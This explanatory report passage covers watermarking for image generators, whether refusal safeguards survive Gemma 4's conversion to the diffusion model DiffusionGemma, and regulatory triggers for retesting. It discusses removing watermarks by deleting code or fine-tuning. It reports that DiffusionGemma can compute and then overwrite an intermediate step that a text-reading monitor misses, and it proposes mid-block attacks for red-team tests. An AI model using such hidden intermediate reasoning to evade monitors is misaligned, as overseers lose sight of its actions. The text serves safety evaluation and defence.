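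A watermark can also use clusters to leave the token probabilities unchanged on average over keys. *A Watermark for Auto-Regressive Image Generation Models* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) introduces C-reweight, which uses the key to propose one of h clusters at random. If the model gives that cluster a probability of at least 1/h, the sampler accepts it. If the probability is half that, the sampler accepts it half the time and otherwise draws from the clusters with probabilities above 1/h. It then picks a token within the chosen cluster using the model's own probabilities.

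On Emu3, C-reweight with 200 clusters detected 98–99% of watermarked pictures at a 0.1% false-positive rate. A strong green list based on previous tokens detected 88–95%. Unigram, the text watermark with one fixed green list, detected 96–99% at the same strength, so most of the improvement may come from not depending on previous tokens. Unlike C-reweight, Unigram changes the model's probabilities.

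Hui, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Images Watermarking Through Lexical Biasing*, also use fixed lists. They prepare 32 lists and choose one at random for each picture, which makes the lists harder to steal, and the detector tries all 32. On RAR, a tenth of the codebook is green, and the bias is so strong that almost every token comes from that tenth. This version detected the watermark in 84% of RAR's pictures after geometric changes, without a synchronization layer. A fixed list doesn't depend on position, so a patch that moves still counts if it encodes to a green token.

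### Next-scale and masked generators

A next-scale model produces several token maps that can be watermarked. Hui and colleagues watermarked only the largest map in VAR, Tian and colleagues' next-scale model, and compared the results with those from two next-token models. The last column shows watermark detection after CtrlRegen, an attack that regenerates the image while keeping its content.

| Model | Ordinary distortions | All regeneration attacks | CtrlRegen |
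|---|---|---|---|
| RAR | 95.6% | 91.7% | 76% |
| VQ-GAN | 90.0% | 86.6% | 61% |
| VAR | 83.0% | 47.3% | 1% |

Hui and colleagues explain that VAR's largest map holds mostly fine detail, which CtrlRegen replaces. Marking coarser maps might help, but they have few tokens, and changing them alters the picture's layout. *Safe-VAR* (2025) handles this trade-off with a trained module that chooses which scales to mark based on the complexity of the picture and the watermark. Tong and colleagues point out that Safe-VAR needs more than 200,000 training images and works only on models like VAR.

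Infinity, the next-scale model whose tokens are strings of bits, allows a more robust watermark. If re-encoding flips one bit of a 16-bit token, the other fifteen bits are still correct even though the token as a whole is wrong. *BitMark* (2025) therefore applies the green-list method to individual bits. According to *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation* (2026), the sampler uses the last few bits to determine which next bit would complete a sequence on the green list, then raises that bit's logit.

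*Luminark* (2026) defines the mark on 64 patches of the picture instead of on noise or tokens. It steers the generator towards that pattern, much as safety guidance steers it away from unsafe content, so the same mark can work with different families. Where it intervenes still depends on the model. It steers the last four scales on two sizes of VAR, but only the last scale on the largest VAR.

In a masked generator, a list based on the previous token would lose much of its signal, as it does in masked language models. A fixed list avoids this problem. Hui and colleagues chose one partly because some image models generate tokens in random order, but they tested it only on autoregressive models. Methods developed for masked text, such as those of Gloaguen and colleagues, could also work on images, but re-encoding errors would make neighbouring tokens even less certain. The best measurements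 on a masked image generator come from a watermark in the model's weights.

### Marks on the finished picture

Marks added after generation avoid all these difficulties. A trained network changes the pixels slightly to embed a message, and a second network reads it back. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Image works this way.

In *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models*, Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of pixel watermark for a diffusion model, DCAE, and an autoregressive model, RAR-XL. The model family made little difference to accuracy. Averaged over many distortions, the detector read 97.8% of the message bits correctly for DCAE and 97.3% for RAR-XL.

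This generality has two drawbacks. Finished-picture marks often hold up poorly when an attacker redraws the picture, as the results for TrustMark and WAM show. Like other safeguards outside the weights, marking becomes optional once the weights are public, because a user can turn it off by deleting one line of code. The same is true of noise marks and green lists.

### Marks in the weights

Developers have to build a watermark into an open model's weights to keep it there. Stable Signature (Fernandez et al., 2023) fine-tunes the decoder of a latent diffusion model so that every image it decodes contains the same message. The decoder works the same way however the latent was produced, so the method should also work for models that generate images as tokens.

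A token model's decoder can be harder to train to add watermarks than a diffusion model's. Rebuffi and colleagues tried to train the decoders of DCAE and RAR-XL to add four existing watermarks designed for finished images. With DCAE's decoder, an average of 78–88% of each watermark's bits could be read correctly. With RAR-XL's, three of the four fell to about 50%, which is chance. The team's own watermark, DistSeal, reached 96.8% with DCAE and 90.6% with RAR-XL. DistSeal changes the latent instead of the pixels, and they suggest that a decoder can reproduce such changes more easily than fine pixel patterns.

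Developers can also train the DistSeal watermark into the generator. They add one fixed message to the latents of the training pictures and continue the usual training, so the model learns to produce marked latents. For a token model, the watermark has to be strong enough to change which tokens the quantizer picks. The table gives the average share of the 64 message bits that the detector read correctly. MaskBit is a masked generator, although Rebuffi and colleagues count it as autoregressive.

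| Generator | Family | Mark added to each latent | Mark built into the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCAE | Diffusion | 95.2% | 94.8% |
| RAR-XL | Autoregressive | 90.6% | 89.1% |
| MaskBit | Masked | 88.7% | 80.6% |

The watermark is weakest in the masked model, MaskBit, but still useful. Its 80.6% accuracy means that about 52 of 64 bits are correct, while chance would give 32 with a standard deviation of 4. The weakness may come more from MaskBit's tokenizer than from its order of generation. The tokenizer compresses each position from 512 numbers to 14 before quantization, and adding the mark after that compression gave only 78.1% accuracy even before training the generator on it.

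Users can still remove these marks. When Rebuffi and colleagues fine-tuned the marked generators on 50 unmarked images, accuracy fell to 70% on DCAE and 65% on RAR-XL with the more aggressive setting. Changing the generator doesn't affect a mark in the decoder, but users can replace the decoder. Rebuffi and colleagues therefore recommend marking the generator when an unmarked decoder is already public, and the decoder when users are likely to fine-tune the generator.

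### Models trained on marked pictures

A watermark can also spread to a new model trained on marked images. Researchers call such a watermark radioactive. A developer could use it to show that a competitor trained a model on its outputs.

A model trained on images with noise watermarks should not inherit the watermark. Training mixes each image with fresh random noise, so the model never learns which noise the image was generated from. *BitMark* likewise states that watermarks for diffusion models are not "radioactive", meaning that they do not pass to new models through training images.

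Token watermarks can carry over to other models, but the tokenizer limits this. *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models* (2025) fine-tuned models on 40,000 watermarked images from other models. The detection score stayed between 95 and 100 when both models were VARs of different sizes, but it fell from 100 to 1 when one was a RAR and the other a VAR, in either direction. RAR and VAR are both autoregressive, so a difference in broad architecture family can't explain the drop. They use different codebooks, and a preference for certain entries in one has no direct equivalent in the other.

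*On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation* describes BitMark's watermark as passing even to diffusion models, which have no codebook. For that to happen, the favoured bits must leave a pattern in the pixels that another model can learn and that Infinity's encoder can still read as bits.

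## What happens to safeguards when a model is converted or mixes two methods?

Developers often build diffusion-based text generators by fine-tuning an autoregressive model that has already had refusal training. The converted model may keep the original's refusals. But refusal training mostly affects the first words of a reply, and the converted model may not generate those words first.

Google DeepMind converted its autoregressive model Gemma 4 in this way. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) announced the result in *DiffusionGemma* on 10 June. Google published the weights of both models, so anyone can compare them.

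### How Gemma 4 became DiffusionGemma

According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), Google built DiffusionGemma from the post-trained version of a Gemma 4 model with 25.2 billion parameters, about 3.8 billion of which are active for each token. The conversion used less than 10% as many tokens as Gemma 4's own training.

In the first stage, the model learned to repair damaged text. Google took blocks of 256 tokens, drew a noise level t between 0 and 1 for each, and replaced each token with probability t by a random one from the vocabulary. The network sees the prompt and all earlier blocks undamaged. Within the damaged block, every position can attend to every other. The loss is

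−Σ log p(xᵢ | x̃, H), summed over all 256 positions i

where x̃ is the damaged block and H is the text before it. LLaDA's loss covers only the hidden positions. Here nothing marks which tokens are wrong, so the loss covers them all.

The second stage used reinforcement learning to improve the replies and produce them in fewer steps. Google adapted the data from Gemma 4's own reinforcement learning. It gives helpfulness, mathematics, coding and instruction-following as examples of this stage's targets, but does not mention refusals there.

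To generate text, the sampler first fills a block with random tokens. At each step, the network predicts a token for every position. The sampler accepts the most certain predictions, up to a limit on their total uncertainty, and replaces the rest with new random tokens. *Blurring the Block Boundaries* (2026) notes that the sampler can later withdraw a token it has accepted. The sampler freezes the block after about 12 steps on average, and at most 48, then starts the next.

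DiffusionGemma uses random-token noise, unlike masked models such as LLaDA and Dream. According to *One Block Ahead* (2026), no other known diffusion language model combines this noise with block-by-block generation, so safety results from masked models may not hold for DiffusionGemma.

The same weights can also still generate from left to right. A user only has to load them into Gemma 4's original architecture.

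### Safety before and after the conversion

Google has not published a comparison of how well the two models refuse. None of the 20 benchmarks in the technical report's main table tests refusals; they cover knowledge, reasoning, coding, instruction-following and tool use. The model card, Google's *diffusiongemma-26B-A4B-it*, reports minimal policy violations and few unjustified refusals in safety tests that Google ran without external filters, but it gives no figures. It compares DiffusionGemma with the older Gemma 3 and 3n, and says DiffusionGemma "significantly outperforms" them.

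That comparison can't show how the conversion affected safety. If Gemma 4 is much safer than Gemma 3, DiffusionGemma could have lost much of that improvement and still be safer than Gemma 3. The card's wording is also nearly the same as in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), and it refers to results "across all model sizes" although DiffusionGemma has only one size. Google may have tested the converted model thoroughly, but readers can't tell from the card.

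In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), Engels, McDougall and colleagues at Google DeepMind did compare the two models on another safety-relevant property, how well an observer can follow their reasoning. Developers increasingly rely on a second model to read a system's written reasoning and look for signs of misuse or deception. The researchers were concerned because DiffusionGemma passes both text and a vector for each position from one step to the next. Each vector blends the tokens the model is considering at that position.

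Engels and colleagues measured the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through something a person can read. If DiffusionGemma's vectors count as unreadable, this chain is up to 28.6 times as long as in Gemma 4. If they count as readable, it is only 1.1 times as long. To decide between the two, they cut each vector down to the tokens with a probability above 3%. The model did as well on capability benchmarks as before. Even in the first steps, more than 85% of the remaining tokens matched or resembled the final text at the same position or nearby, so the lower figure seems closer to the truth.

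A monitor that read the models' full responses also did about equally well on both. This result is reassuring, but it comes mostly from long replies, which span many blocks and whose reasoning still runs in order from one block to the next. Within a single block, DiffusionGemma can do things that its final text doesn't show. In one example, the researchers asked for a number sequence with certain 3s replaced by the word "Gold". The model first wrote the 3, used it to work out later numbers, and then overwrote it. A monitor that reads only finished text would miss a harmful intermediate step that was overwritten in this way.

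### A test with one set of weights

The missing refusal comparison would be fairly easy to run because DiffusionGemma has two decoding modes. It needs the same harmful and harmless prompts in three settings:

- Gemma 4, left to right
- DiffusionGemma's weights, left to right
- DiffusionGemma's weights, by diffusion

The gap between the first two settings comes from the fine-tuning, and the gap between the last two comes from the way of generating, including the change in attention. If attacks succeed 5%, 12% and 30% of the time in the three settings, fine-tuning accounts for 7 points of the increase and diffusion decoding for 18. A developer would address the fine-tuning gap with more refusal training and the decoding gap by changing the sampler or the any-order training.

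Google's capability scores, all with the model's reasoning mode on, already allow this kind of breakdown.

| Benchmark | Gemma 4 | DiffusionGemma, left to right | DiffusionGemma, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2026) | 88.3 | 84.2 | 69.1 |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 82.3 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench v6) | 77.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 |
| Customer service (Tau2 Retail) | 85.5 | 75.4 | 71.5 |
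| Following instructions (IFEval) | 98.7 | 97.2 | 97.4 |

Diffusion decoding causes most of the loss in mathematics, while the fine-tuning causes most of it in coding and customer service. Instruction-following hardly changes. Refusals could follow any of these patterns, so the capability scores don't show how refusals will change.

There is some evidence that decoding also affects refusals. Rahimi, Hirshel and colleagues conclude in *Step-Wise Refusal Dynamics in Autoregressive and Diffusion Language Models* that the choice between autoregressive and diffusion sampling plays a central role in safety, separately from what the model has learned.

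DiffusionGemma writes shorter replies than Gemma 4 and occasionally gets stuck repeating a word, so testers should check that a low attack success rate doesn't just reflect broken answers. They also need enough prompts, because with 1,000 in each setting and success rates near 10%, a difference of less than about 2.6 points could be chance. They should add attacks that only one mode allows, such as fixing harmful words in the middle of a block.

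The test would take even less computing with smaller conversions. Kuiper and Bagheri (2026), in *BYOD*, converted four autoregressive models, from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, in three to four hours each on a single graphics processor. They froze the original weights and trained only an added adapter, so removing the adapter and restoring the causal mask recovers the original model exactly. They compared each conversion with its parent on nine benchmarks, none of which measured safety. Multiple-choice scores held up well, but the Gemma conversion solved only 25.6% of the problems on one coding test, compared with 74.0% for its parent. Running a set of harmful prompts through all eight models would show whether refusals hold up like the knowledge tested by multiple-choice questions or decline like the Gemma conversion's coding skill.

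### What a conversion probably does to each safeguard

Some refusal behaviour should survive, because DiffusionGemma starts from safety-trained weights and still processes the prompt from left to right. But further training can weaken refusals even when the training examples are harmless, as it did with LLaDA and Dream. Wang and colleagues found that masked models settle on a refusal in the earliest steps, and the same may be true of DiffusionGemma. However, a masked model normally keeps harmful words once it has filled them in, while DiffusionGemma can overwrite them. In principle it could start a harmful answer and replace it with a refusal before the block is finished, but nobody has reported whether it does.

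Methods that change the sampler would need adapting. Wang and colleagues protect masked models by committing a refusal word early. In DiffusionGemma, the next step might remove that word, so the sampler would have to put it back each time.

Refusal training is easier to extend. Google's fine-tuning toolkit sums two losses, one for predicting the next token and one for repairing a damaged block, so a developer can train refusals into both decoding modes at once. The A2D method of Jeung and colleagues would take more work, because the toolkit trains the model to restore damaged text, while A2D requires training it to replace the whole block with end-of-sequence tokens when the damaged text is a harmful reply.

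DiffusionGemma's predicted reply length may also give a usable early warning that it is about to answer a harmful request. Engels and colleagues found that after a single step, the model can predict roughly where its reply will end. For a two-sentence explanation of photosynthesis, it predicted no text after about position 55, and the finished reply had 50 tokens. Refusals are usually short, so a short predicted reply to a request for detailed instructions probably means the model is about to refuse, while a long one might be a reason to run a closer check. Checking length would miss short harmful answers, so it could only supplement a filter.

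Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma allow a better-controlled test of steering than earlier work did. Shnaidman and colleagues found a refusal direction in LLaDA that worked across English and Chinese, but their null result on Llama 3 came from a separately trained model. DiffusionGemma was built from Gemma 4 and probably still shares most of its internal coordinates, much as the two FLUX models did. If a refusal direction copied from Gemma 4 failed in DiffusionGemma, that would be much better evidence that the generation method matters.

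A green-list watermark would work as usual in the left-to-right mode. In the diffusion mode, the developer would have to raise the green tokens' logits at every step, including the last. When the sampler stops, it outputs the highest-scoring token at every position, so a mark applied only to the tokens drawn at earlier steps could vanish. A mark applied only at the last step would change very few words, because the sampler normally stops early only once the model is almost certain of the whole block. Raising the logits at every step would also change the model's apparent certainty, and so the order in which it accepts tokens. The same detector could work for both modes.

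### Mercury 3

Mercury 3 is a commercial diffusion language model from Inception. Constantin (2026), in *Inception's Mercury 3*, reports that it came out in October 2026, generates more than 1,000 tokens a second and accepts a million tokens of context. Inception also used groups of Mercury 3 agents to improve the model.

Less evidence is available for Mercury than for DiffusionGemma. No outside group had published a test of Mercury 3 when it came out. For the previous version, Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5* covers quality, speed, price and customers but includes no safety results. Inception may still have done safety testing, since a launch post is not a system card, but customers can't learn from the post how often the model refuses or how well it withstands attacks.

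Outsiders who can use a model only through a company's interface can send it harmful prompts, but they usually can't choose the decoding order or hold chosen words in place in an unfinished reply. They could measure Mercury's overall safety, but they couldn't tell whether diffusion is responsible for it.

High speed makes it more practical to filter only the finished reply. At 1,000 tokens a second, a 500-token reply takes half a second, so the user waits only briefly. Voice services are an exception. One of Inception's customers runs telephone agents with a median response time of about 170 milliseconds, and a check that took another 100 milliseconds would lengthen the pause by more than half.

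### Text in blocks and pictures by flow

DiffusionGemma is both a converted model and a mixed design. It generates blocks in order but can generate the words within each block in any order, so safeguards for autoregressive models apply at the boundaries between blocks, and safeguards for any-order models apply inside each block.

A 256-token block is long enough to hold a complete refusal and many complete harmful answers. For a short reply with no visible reasoning, the decision to refuse is therefore made entirely within the first block, where left-to-right safeguards don't help. If that block complies with a harmful request, then once it is frozen the model is in much the same position as an autoregressive model that has begun to comply. Training on replies that turn from harm to refusal, as Qi and colleagues proposed for autoregressive models, should then be useful from the second block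 onwards. With reasoning switched on, DiffusionGemma's replies averaged about 4,000 tokens on Google's benchmarks, or about 16 blocks, so a monitor has many chances to step in.

*Blurring the Block Boundaries* speeds up generation by working on future blocks before the current one is finished. A filter that checks each block has to wait until the sampler can no longer change that block. A developer who adopts such a sampler changes the order of generation without changing the model's weights.

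Models such as BAGEL mix methods, generating text autoregressively and images with flow. The table shows which kinds of safeguard suit each part of these models.

| Part of the model | Preventing harmful output | Watermark | Check before the output is finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, token by token or between blocks | refusal training, including on harmful openings | green list from preceding tokens | ordinary text filter |
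| Text, inside a block | refusal training on damaged or partly hidden replies | two-sided or joint marks | filter trained on drafts |
| Pictures, by flow | concept erasure or guidance on velocity | pattern in the starting noise | image filter on the estimated clean picture |

The parts of a mixed model affect each other, so choosing the right safeguard for each part is not enough. A model like BAGEL may refuse to describe something in words but still draw it if the request goes straight to the image part. Refusals by the chat model, like those in GPT-4o, help only if every image request passes through that model first. If the model writes its own description of a picture and then draws from it, a filter on the user's prompt does not check that description, so the developer should also filter the text that the image part receives.

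Another risk is that training a model to erase nudity from its pictures may change weights it also uses for text. A developer who erases a concept from one medium should test refusals and ordinary answers in the other.

### Which rules call for new tests?

A rule can require new safety tests when a model uses more computing power, becomes more capable, or changes in design. A conversion like DiffusionGemma's could easily fail to trigger the first two conditions, because it took a small fraction of the original training and lowered most capability scores. Kuiper and Bagheri put the computing cost of one of their conversions at about $11.

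The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models applies only to those that pose systemic risk. DiffusionGemma has 3.8 billion active parameters, so it would have needed about 440 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token. It is almost certainly below the threshold, although the European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds.

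The Act's marking duty depends on the output instead. Providers of systems that generate synthetic text, images, audio or video must make the output machine-detectable as artificial, as far as technically feasible. Converting a model doesn't change this duty, but the old watermark may no longer satisfy it. A provider that changes the generator therefore has a practical reason to retest detection.

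Company policies also tend to focus on capability. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* says that Google's safety testing follows its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets thresholds according to what a model can do. NVIDIA's card for the same model, *diffusiongemma 26b a4b it*, tells companies to run additional tests on data from their own use case before deployment. That advice is sensible, but it applies to any model put into a product, whether or not its design has changed.

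The clearest call for tests after a change of architecture is in *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters*, where Engels and colleagues recommend that developers audit new architectures that do more of their computation in a form people can't directly read. This would include DiffusionGemma, even though it is small and less capable than its parent. The recommendation is not a company commitment, and it concerns transparency, so it would not by itself require anyone to measure refusals again.
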